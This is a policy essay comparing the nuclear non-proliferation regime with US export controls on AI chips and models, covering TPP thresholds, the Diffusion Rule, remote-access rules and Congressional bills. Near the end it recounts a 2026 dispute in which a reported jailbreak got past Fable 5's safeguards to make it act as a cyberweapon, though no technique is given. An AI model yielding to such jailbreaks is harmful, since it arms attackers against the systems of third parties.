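Nuti's account fits the dates better, since French and Chinese defiance coincided with a growing balance of terror. That balance also explains why Washington would put a deal with Moscow ahead of its allies' wishes. But the two explanations are compatible, because mutual vulnerability gave the superpowers a reason to cooperate, and their unruly allies were a shared problem they could work on.

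### Who joins, who gets paid and who gets punished

Verdier models the other side of the arrangement, the offer to latecomers. Two neighbouring rivals each decide whether to build a bomb, which costs *c*. If only one builds, it gains *z* in influence and the other loses *z*, so *z* measures how bitter the rivalry is. If both build, the gains and losses in influence cancel out, and each is left with only the cost *c*. A country is therefore better off by *z* − *c* if it builds, whatever its neighbour does.

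To change its mind, the nuclear powers can offer a reward *a* for joining the treaty and threaten a penalty *d* for staying out. The country joins if

a + d ≥ z − c

A country with no serious enemies might need only a small inducement to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the standard terms are enough. Mexico, Peru and Morocco signed readily. A country that needs more, as South Korea did, gets a separate deal, usually a promise of protection. Putting that larger inducement into the treaty itself would be wasteful, because countries like Mexico would get it too. If a country needs far more than that, the superpowers stop trying to persuade it and punish it for staying out, which at least makes staying out less attractive to others.

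A country might also sign and cheat. If inspectors miss a cheat with probability *q*, and *s* is the punishment for getting caught, honesty pays only if

(1 − q) × (a + s) ≥ z − c

For the country that needs 4, reward and punishment must add up to 5 if inspectors catch 80 per cent of cheats, and to 20 if they catch only 20 per cent. Poorer inspection therefore requires larger rewards or harsher punishments.

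Verdier treats the nuclear powers as a single player that has already settled its internal differences. That assumption is reasonable for the superpowers of 1975, but applying it to the United States and China takes for granted the hardest thing to forecast, which is whether they will settle their differences.

### How many got through

In 1963 Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade. The Pentagon estimated that year that eight more countries would acquire them, for a total of twelve. Nine countries have them today, although more than thirty have explored acquiring them.

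Gheorghe attributes much of the slowdown to the suppliers' cartel. Seven countries got the bomb between 1945 and 1974, when the superpowers' rivalry was intense and exporters competed freely. Two did so between 1975 and 1990, and only one between 1991 and 2014, when the United States had no equal. This comparison somewhat overstates the cartel's effect, because two of the first seven were the superpowers themselves, and the countries that wanted a bomb most had already built one before the cartel existed. But in the late 1970s twelve countries were seeking the bomb or the means to build one quickly, and by 2014 only Saudi Arabia was still trying to acquire the means.

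Seven countries besides the superpowers have the bomb now, and they got it in several ways.

| Country | First test | How it got through |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1952 | Had worked on the American bomb, and overcame US resistance long before the treaty |
| France | 1960 | Built its own bomb before the treaty, against American wishes |
| China | 1964 | Received Soviet aid before the two countries fell out |
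| Israel | None acknowledged | Bought a French reactor, then agreed with Washington to keep its weapons secret |
| India | 1974 | Played suppliers off against each other and stayed out of the treaty |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Smuggled technology while Washington needed its help in Afghanistan |
| North Korea | 2006 | Used smuggling networks and left the treaty |

South Africa also built a few bombs, then dismantled them around 1990.

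The United States often relaxed its non-proliferation policy when something else seemed more urgent. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said that Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being". Nicholas Miller and Or Rabinowitz, whose work Maddux and Macdonald discuss, view American policy more favourably. When the United States failed to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, it pressed each of them not to test or declare its weapons, so that their neighbours would have less reason to follow. This worked for decades with Israel, but Pakistan tested its weapons in 1998.

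Leniency toward latecomers caused lasting problems for the leading states. Dalton (2026) points out in *"Friendly" Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents* that Pakistan's programme later supplied technology to North Korea, Iran and Libya, and that American officials now worry about Pakistani missiles that could reach the United States. The Soviet Union fought China on their border in 1969, five years after China tested the bomb that Soviet aid had made possible.

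A latecomer faces the most danger before it has a usable arsenal. Dalton thinks this period might end only when a country has 100 or more weapons that could survive an attack. Israel bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007. Israel and the United States sabotaged Iranian nuclear facilities with a computer attack, then bombed some of them in 2025. Bas and Coe argue in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016) that a state that can't get a deal will watch its rival's programme and attack only when the rival seems about to succeed. Because it can't see the programme clearly, it may wait too long or start a war by mistake. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because it wrongly believed that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme.

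### Fissile material and chips

Frontier AI depends on chips much as a bomb depends on fissile material, and the chips are harder to make. Pakistan and North Korea produced their own fissile material without being rich, but no country with similarly limited wealth can make advanced AI chips. It is therefore easier to stop latecomers from producing the key input for AI than the one for nuclear weapons.

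AI chips are harder to keep out of a country than plutonium. Inspectors account for plutonium by the kilogram, and hardly anyone has a legitimate use for a few spare kilograms, whereas companies buy AI chips in huge numbers for ordinary business.

The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that figure is fairly stable because it depends on physics. The number of chips needed for a given level of AI, however, falls as researchers find better methods. If that number halved every year, a system that took 100,000 chips today would take about 3,000 in five years. A cartel that wanted to keep everyone below a fixed level of ability would have to keep lowering its limit on chips.

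A leading state in AI would have an easier task if it only wanted to stay ahead of latecomers, rather than deny them a particular ability. A nuclear latecomer needs to succeed only once, because a bomb of 1945 design would still deter an invader. A five-year-old AI system might be nearly useless against a new one, so its owner would have to keep finding chips to stay in the race. Leading states could therefore keep latecomers from the frontier even if they couldn't keep them from eventually gaining any particular ability. However, a latecomer may need only a fixed level of ability, for instance if it wants a system that can design a biological weapon.

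### Test explosions and training runs

Seismometers around the world can detect a nuclear test. A country can skip the test, as Israel did, but it still needs a reactor or an enrichment plant, and other governments usually learn of these eventually.

Training a model produces no such signal. Its buildings and power supply make a large data centre easy to see, but satellite images don't show whether the chips inside are training a model or answering customers' questions. Smaller projects don't even stand out. The 4,000 processors that Mistral used for Large 4 would draw about 8 megawatts, at 2 kilowatts each with cooling, which is unremarkable for a data centre.

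This makes exclusion harder. In the formula for cheating, *q* is higher, so the leaders have to promise or threaten more to get the same compliance. Preventive attacks are also harder to time, because a government that waits until a rival is about to succeed needs to know roughly when that will be, and a training run may take months where a bomb programme takes years. The leaders could reduce *q* by inspecting data centres or putting monitoring devices in chips, but the latecomers would have to agree to this.

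### Warheads and weights

Stealing a nuclear warhead gives the thief only one weapon. Even with a stolen design, most of the work of building a bomb remains. Soviet spies passed on detailed information about the American bomb, but the Soviet Union still needed reactors and uranium, and it did not produce its own bomb until four years after Hiroshima.

Anyone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. The theft would also be almost impossible to reverse. South Africa dismantled its bombs and inspectors checked its records, but nobody could confirm that a country had deleted every copy of a file. AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons in this respect, and one careless developer could undo much of what a cartel had achieved by controlling chips.

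### Military use and commercial value

The nuclear cartel restricted the dangerous technology, enrichment and reprocessing plants, but went on selling reactors, because a country can run power stations on imported fuel without owning such plants. AI cannot be divided as cleanly, because the ability to write software is close to the ability to attack it. The best substitute is to sell access to a model while keeping the weights. This would resemble selling a reactor while controlling its fuel, and would give the leaders a reward they could offer latecomers and later withdraw.

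That reward would have to be very large. Germany and Japan gave up nuclear weapons and still got rich under American protection, but a country might not get rich without superintelligence. Most countries preferred a world with few nuclear weapons, so the superpowers had to coerce only a handful. Few would want just two countries to have superintelligence, unless they feared the technology itself or trusted the owners to share. There would therefore be many more "spoilers", in the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model.

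AI exporters would also have more to lose than nuclear exporters did. France and West Germany resisted American pressure over a few nuclear contracts. The market for AI is much larger, and a supplier that refuses a customer may lose that customer to a competitor.

Civilian uses help the enforcers by letting a government caught pursuing a bomb claim that its programme was peaceful all along. *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Pauly, 2021) argues that this makes it easier for the government to back down. A government caught training a forbidden model could likewise turn its data centre over to hospitals and banks and deny that it had ever planned anything else. But it could later go back to training the model there, so the leading states would still have to watch the data centre.

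### How long cooperation took

Nineteen years passed between the first Soviet test and the signing of the NPT, and another seven before the suppliers' group existed. Britain, France, China, Israel and India all built nuclear devices in that time. If AI follows the same order, the United States and China would compete for years before any joint effort to exclude others, and both would arm or equip their friends in the meantime. With Chinese models only months behind American ones, other developers might catch up before the two leaders agreed to stop them.

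The nuclear cartel also worked only because both superpowers controlled something that latecomers needed. The Soviet Union had its own reactors and uranium, and allies that relied on it. China does not control the supply of the best chips, so the United States could exclude many countries from advanced AI without Chinese help. Neither superpower could do the same alone with nuclear weapons in the 1960s.

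Today's rivalry would make a new cartel hard to run. Gheorghe expects great powers to regulate a dangerous market less well the more intense their rivalry is, especially if there are more than two of them. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) warns that competition among the United States, China and Russia is eroding even the old nuclear arrangement. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) add that polarised politics at home and a loss of legitimacy abroad make American pressure less effective. Dalton lists Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea, Sweden and Ukraine as friendly countries where people are now publicly debating whether to have the bomb. Several of them gave up the bomb because they trusted American protection, and they would need the same kind of trust to accept a promise to share superintelligence.

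## Denying chips and computing power

The United States, with help from a few allies, has withheld the best AI chips from China since October 2022. If the leading states mean to shut everyone else out, as the forecast says, their controls should eventually reach friendly countries too. An American rule of January 2025 would have extended controls to most of the world, but the next administration withdrew it before anyone had to comply.

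| Date | Measure | Effect on China | Effect on friendly countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad chip controls | Loses the best chips and chipmaking machines | Almost none |
| October 2023 | Tightening | Loses some weaker chips; Chinese companies abroad need licences | Some need licences, usually granted |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Stays shut out | National caps for most; withdrawn in May 2025 |
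| April to August 2025 | H20 decisions | Loses the H20 chip, then gets it back | None |
| January 2026 | H200 licences | Can buy a much better chip, with conditions | None |
| November 2026 | Remote access rule | Needs licences for large-scale use of chips abroad | Local companies in five more countries need licences |
| December 2026 | Bills in Congress | Would lose the best chips by law | Exports by trusted American companies would get easier |

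### How Washington controls a factory in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its chips in California with specialised software, most of it American. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan by projecting patterns of light onto silicon, layer after layer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light from ASML's machines. Other machines deposit, etch and inspect the layers, and many come from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. The processor then goes into a package with stacks of fast memory, mostly from South Korea.

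A chip sale from Taiwan to China would normally be a matter for Taiwan, but the United States claims authority over it through the foreign direct product rule. The rule extends American export law to foreign-made items whose makers used certain American technology, software or equipment. Every factory that makes leading AI chips uses some of these, so the rule covers even a chip that a Chinese company designs and orders from TSMC. A manufacturer that defied the rule could lose the American machines and spare parts its factories need.

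Denying a country chips works quickly, but it gives that country a reason to make its own. The United States therefore restricts chipmaking machines as well. Without extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, Chinese factories have to print fine patterns through repeated exposures on older machines, which takes longer and spoils more chips. No American company makes advanced lithography machines, so the United States depends on allies to withhold them. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019.

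American rules measure chips by their total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,800. Officials also use TPP to set limits for data centres and whole countries.

### The ban on China

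The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued the first broad rules in October 2022. As *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains, the rules stopped the sale to Chinese organisations of the chips most useful for AI, and restricted the machines and software that China would need to make competitive chips. They left out gaming chips and other consumer devices. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) describes their purpose as constraining both military and commercial systems in potential adversary countries.

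Nvidia soon found a way to keep selling to China. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia slowed the connections on its chips for China and left most of their processing power intact. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and added lower limits for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP of about 2,370 is just below one of the new limits, 2,400. The H20 also has very fast memory, which matters a great deal for running a model but isn't measured by TPP.

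The 2023 tightening also affected more countries. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, it required licences, which officials would normally refuse, for Macau and all 22 countries under an American arms embargo. Companies based in those places needed licences wherever they operated. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that this still applies to their foreign subsidiaries, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports. A Chinese company therefore still needs a licence if it takes delivery in Malaysia.

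From 2023, chip exports to some countries on good terms with Washington, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, also required licences, though BIS was inclined to grant them. The main worry was that the chips would end up in China.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Belfield, who called the US chip controls of 2022 and 2023 "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime". But the nuclear non-proliferation regime also restrained American allies, while the chip controls mainly targeted China, along with pariah states that were unlikely to build frontier AI anyway.

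### Rationing the rest of the world

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which fitted the comparison much better. It extended licensing for advanced chips to the whole world but exempted favoured buyers. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Canada, France and Japan, kept almost unrestricted access. China and the other embargoed countries stayed shut out. All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Brazil, were in a middle tier.

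Each middle-tier country could import advanced chips with a combined TPP of 790 million between 2025 and 2027. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) puts that at about 50,000 H100s and notes that the cap applied to countries as different as Switzerland and Saudi Arabia. This was a small allowance for three years, given that Elon Musk's company xAI had put 100,000 H100s into a single data centre in 2024.

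To estimate roughly what a country could have done with its allowance, suppose it put all 50,000 chips into one data centre and trained a model for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40 per cent of the chips' theoretical speed, which is typical for large training runs.

50,000 × 990 trillion × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations

The rule treated a closed model as sensitive once its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. A middle-tier country could have used its entire allowance to train a model just above that threshold, but it could not have kept up as the leaders' models grew.

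The rule also created an export category for the weights of these large closed models, so an American company would have needed a licence to store them in most countries. Open weights were exempt. A government in the middle tier could have rented access to a leading American model, but it would have struggled to train a comparable one or get a copy. The forecast predicts this kind of denial.

BIS's reasons combined fear of rivals with fear of misuse. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites intelligence assessments that advanced models could aid armed forces, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and make it easier for non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction. In *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the agency wrote that it wanted to limit the spread of "the most advanced AI models and largest clusters at any given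 time". The last four words suggest that BIS wanted to keep other countries behind the frontier, not just deny them a particular ability.

The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) also described the rule as a set of measures to bar everyone except the United States and selected allies from frontier development. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argued that middle-tier countries could improve their access but never get the best.

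But the caps did not count chips owned by data-centre operators that BIS had individually approved. Companies from anywhere except Macau and the embargoed countries could be approved if they met American standards for computer security, staff and supply chains. Poland could have hosted far more than 50,000 H100s if the chips' owners had accepted these terms. The web edition of Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* argues that BIS restricted everybody first and exempted some afterwards to gain leverage over data-centre companies, which would then have to report where their chips were. The reporting was meant to stop chips from leaking to China.

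The rule could serve both purposes, since its caps on friendly countries made smuggling through them harder and also preserved the American lead over them. Even so, the rule is the best evidence that Washington might one day shut out nearly everyone. Officials wrote a system for doing so, justified it on national security grounds and divided the European Union by putting France and Poland in different tiers.

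### Why the rule failed

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Chip companies, allies and partner countries had protested the rule. The administration promised a replacement but produced no new worldwide system in the next eighteen months.

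The US government itself had an interest in sales. In July 2025 the White House ordered a single government strategy to promote American AI technology and standards abroad, with diplomatic and financial support for AI export packages. The Commerce Department had planned to ration chips, but by April 2026 it was helping companies sell them by inviting proposals for these packages (Federal Register, 2026). Supporters of this policy argue that countries which build on American technology will depend on it, and that China will supply those that can't get it. Sales to other countries can also help pay for the research that keeps the leader ahead.

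This is the strongest evidence so far against general exclusion, because the United States had the legal authority and a finished rule but decided that the drawbacks were too great.

The repeal is weaker evidence about a future in which superintelligence looks close. AI was much less capable in May 2025 than it is now, and the new president had political reasons to discard his predecessor's last-minute rule. The American government also kept the means to try again, because BIS retained the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips when it formally removed most of the rule in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. BIS did delete the export category for model weights.

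### Selling to the rival

The administration also loosened its controls on chip sales to China, after first tightening them. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 chip to China, which stopped sales. In July it said that it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. This agreement suggests that the government did not consider the sales a threat to national survival.

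In December 2025 Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell China the H200 if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, more than six times that of the H20. The Federal Register (2026) published the conditions on January 15. Exporters had to show that the sales wouldn't delay American orders or use up factory capacity that American customers needed. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half the number that went to customers in the United States. Buyers had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory had to check the chips' technical capabilities before they left the United States.

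The limit of one half was generous. By Segal's figures, the United States had about five times as much AI computing power as China in May 2025, so giving China one chip for every two in America would have narrowed the gap. It would not have closed the gap, because American companies were by then buying mostly newer chips. The administration was using controls to keep China a generation behind while still making money from it. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that documents show the administration approved huge chip sales to Chinese companies.

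China also has some leverage to make the United States postpone restrictions. In September 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its blacklists to companies largely owned by blacklisted firms. On October 9, China announced tighter controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. After Trump met Xi in South Korea, China suspended those controls and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule until November 9, 2026, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025).

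The chip companies pushed in the same direction. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia led a 2025 lobbying campaign against the Gain AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer scarce chips to American customers before selling them to China. The White House supported Nvidia, and Congress dropped the measure from its annual defence bill. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that Nvidia and its competitor AMD lobbied the administration again in September 2026, against new limits on sales to China. Senator Elizabeth Warren warned that company profits might override national security.

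These decisions seem to result from a contest between officials who fear China, companies that want to sell to it and a president who wants a trade deal, and the winner has changed several times. Security concerns alone would explain few of them.

### Chips that never enter China

Export controls leave a gap because a company can use chips without owning them or bringing them into its country. A laboratory in Beijing can rent a data centre in Malaysia and train a model there over the internet. This was legal for years. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and repeated that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

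A scandal at Nvidia helped change the policy. US prosecutors are examining whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's products, took part in smuggling them to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Lawmakers have questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about whether he knowingly helped chips reach China. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule that followed as the first policy response to the affair, although officials had been working on remote access for much longer.

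The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that they will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies from China or another embargoed country. The threshold is a total TPP of 12 million. An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, less than a fifth of the number of processors that Mistral used to train Large 4.

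Several details make the rule hard to avoid. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't escape the rule by dividing a large cluster into small pieces. The rule also applies if somebody buys chips for another purpose and later rents them to a Chinese customer. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. A Chinese company could still rent a few hundred chips in each of several unconnected places. That might be enough to answer customers' questions, but not to do a large training run, because the chips in such a run must exchange data constantly.

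BIS issued the rule but didn't write it. Its statement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council. (The "super intelligence" in the title means AI in general.) *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Control over chips may be moving from trade officials to security officials, who will probably worry less about lost sales.

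The same rule also affected friendly countries. It restored the licence requirements that many countries had faced before the Diffusion Rule, and extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. BIS cited the risk of diversion to China. Companies with headquarters in the United States don't need the new licences in those five countries if the exporter reports the transactions.

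An American cloud company with a data centre in São Paulo can import the latest chips and file a report, while a Brazilian start-up in the same city has to wait for Washington to decide on a licence. Brazil can still get plenty of computing power, but much of it will probably belong to foreigners, who could switch it off in a dispute. Washington could also easily start refusing licences later. The licence requirement is much less restrictive than the Diffusion Rule's caps, and the stated target is still China, but it shows how controls on a rival can come to restrict a friendly country that nobody regards as dangerous.

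### What Congress would add

Congress has been more consistent than the White House. When the administration moved to approve H200 sales in December 2025, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act. It would have Congress review chip sales to adversaries much as it reviews arms sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that lawmakers added a version of it to the annual defence bill in July 2026, along with the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, and that Beijing objected. The Chip Security Act would require ways to check where exported chips are, and the Match Act concerns chipmaking machines, including ASML's.

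All three were in the House's final text of the defence bill on December 9, and The Business Times expected Congress to pass it within days. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Blackwell is Nvidia's successor to the H100 and H200.

In April, U.S. senators from both parties introduced a Senate version of the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). It would prohibit licences for any data-centre chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more, which would cover Blackwell but not the H200. It would also end every existing licence for weaker controlled chips and refuse new ones until the government had sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". After that, officials could approve a sale only if they certified that it wouldn't reduce the American advantage over the buyer's country in total computing power. The bill also limits memory speed,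 so it would cover another chip like the H20.

The Senate bill's restrictions apply to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, and to any other embargoed countries the secretary of state designates. But the bill would make some exports to all other countries easier. A "trusted" American company could send chips to any of them without the usual licence, as long as the company or a subsidiary kept ownership and control of the chips. Mast likewise promised that the House bill "supercharges exports of American AI to allies and partners", in the words of the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance*.

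Even the strictest members of Congress, then, want countries like Brazil and Poland to get computing power from American companies, not to go without it. That would make it easier for a later American government to exclude these countries, since Washington has more control over a data centre that Microsoft owns than over chips already sold to a foreign company. But a country that rented enough computing power could also train its own models, unless the supplier or the American government forbade it.

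### How far the controls have held China back

The controls account for only part of the fivefold American advantage in computing power. American companies were also spending far more on data centres, and would have led without any restrictions. Even with that advantage, the best American model is only about three months ahead of the best Chinese one.

Smuggling is part of the explanation. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody counts the chips that get through. The middle estimate would be nearly three times the Diffusion Rule's three-year allowance for a middle-tier country. A headline beside The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access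 Rule* links one former Megaspeed executive to more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. At an assumed $35,000 per chip, that would be about 200,000 chips, though some of the sales may have been lawful.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the controls alone provide no way to verify who uses a chip after it is sold, or to detect whether it passed through a third country. Officials mostly have to trust paperwork to know where an H100 is, which is why the Chip Security Act's sponsors want the chips to be traceable.

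Chinese engineers have also learned to get more out of limited hardware. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) examined software published by Chinese companies and found signs of which chips they used. Tencent, for example, had used Nvidia's A100, a controlled chip, in earlier research. Other laboratories had trained leading models on H20s and similar chips that were legal at the time. The paper concludes that better software can overcome controls based on hardware thresholds. That is true for reaching a given level of ability, but the leading developers can use the same software on more and better chips.

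China's own production is harder to judge. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. That estimate is old, and China has strong reasons to expand production. The Senate bill would require the government to estimate Chinese output for 2026 and 2027, and to determine whether China would slow its chip programme if it could buy American chips. Graylin and other critics think the controls speed that programme up. If they are right, each year of controls makes the next year's less effective. But Chinese companies would have to match foreign chips in both quantity and quality without the best chipmaking machines.

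The clearest sign that computing power still constrains Chinese developers comes from Moonshot, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best open-weight model. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Business Times report of November 2026, cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas data centres. The new rule could cut off that access from February, depending on how many licences BIS grants.

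Suppose that Moonshot releases a new Kimi model every six months and that each arrives three months behind the best closed models. Moonshot's best model would then be nine months behind just before each new release, and six months behind on average. If Moonshot released one a year instead, the lag would reach 15 months and average nine. The real effect could be larger, because a developer with fewer chips may also produce weaker models. It could be smaller if Moonshot finds chips elsewhere.

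On these figures, even a complete loss of overseas access would leave one of China's best developers less than a year behind on average. Such a delay would fall far short of exclusion, but it could still be decisive if AI had begun to speed up its own development.

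## Restricting who may use the strongest models

The United States can withhold AI models as well as chips. This could hold back foreign AI laboratories, not just foreign banks and hospitals. Although the laboratories train their own models, developers increasingly use AI to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. Once models do most of that work, a laboratory without the best model will be at a disadvantage, much as it would be if it couldn't hire the best researchers.

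Suppose that the best model lets a laboratory work twice as fast as it could without AI, and that the best model anyone can download lets it work 1.8 times as fast. A laboratory that can use only the downloadable model works at 90 per cent of the leader's speed and needs about 13 months to do what the leader does in a year. If the best model instead makes work 20 times as fast and the downloadable one 8 times, the laboratory works at 40 per cent of the leader's speed and needs 30 months.

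Those figures are invented, and the real ones are uncertain. The present loss is probably closer to the first case, because a laboratory cut off from American models could use Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is only about three months behind by Raschka's estimate. Foreign laboratories are at a disadvantage even without government restrictions, because an American company can use its newest model for research before selling it to anyone. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in June 2026 for mandatory outside tests of four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research, which could worsen the other three.

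### Eighteen days in June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. It gave Mythos only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that blocked most cybersecurity work. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, and only Glasswing partners could use it.

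Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about both models. It required Anthropic to get a licence before providing them "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in News Times (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own employees if they were neither citizens nor permanent residents. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans.

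The letter did not explain the security concern. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side, as later given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards and made it work as a cyberweapon. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls when the company refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials also worried about unauthorised Chinese access.

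Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said the jailbreak had revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any jailbreak. It argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law with clear rules and a fair process.

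The company and the government then spent two weeks reviewing the evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in one case the jailbroken model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, and that all eight other models tested could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the ban denied foreigners an ability that Moonshot already offered.

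In a letter on June 26, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. The letter did not mention Fable 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The partners were "more than 100 American institutions", a phrase quoted in the blogger thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*. On June 30 the government lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The company promised officials earlier access to future models, and computing power to test them.

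| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | On general sale | Selected partners | Not yet released |
| June 12 to 26 | No customers | No customers | Not yet released |
| June 26 to 30 | No customers | Over 100 American organisations | A few partners known to the government |
| From July 1 | On general sale worldwide | American organisations, with foreign partners still under discussion | Approved for general release on July 8 |

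### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. The bureau had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick's letter was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

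The letter's legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two provisions that the letter cited. One concerns military intelligence in a few countries, such as China and Russia, although the letter applied to the whole world. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Neither provision establishes that a person in London who types a question and reads the answer has received an export. The model's weights never leave Anthropic's servers, and the bureau has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

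The government could answer that a user can copy some of a model's ability by distillation. The Harvard essay expresses doubt that this argument would be enough. Engineers can also, with much work, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

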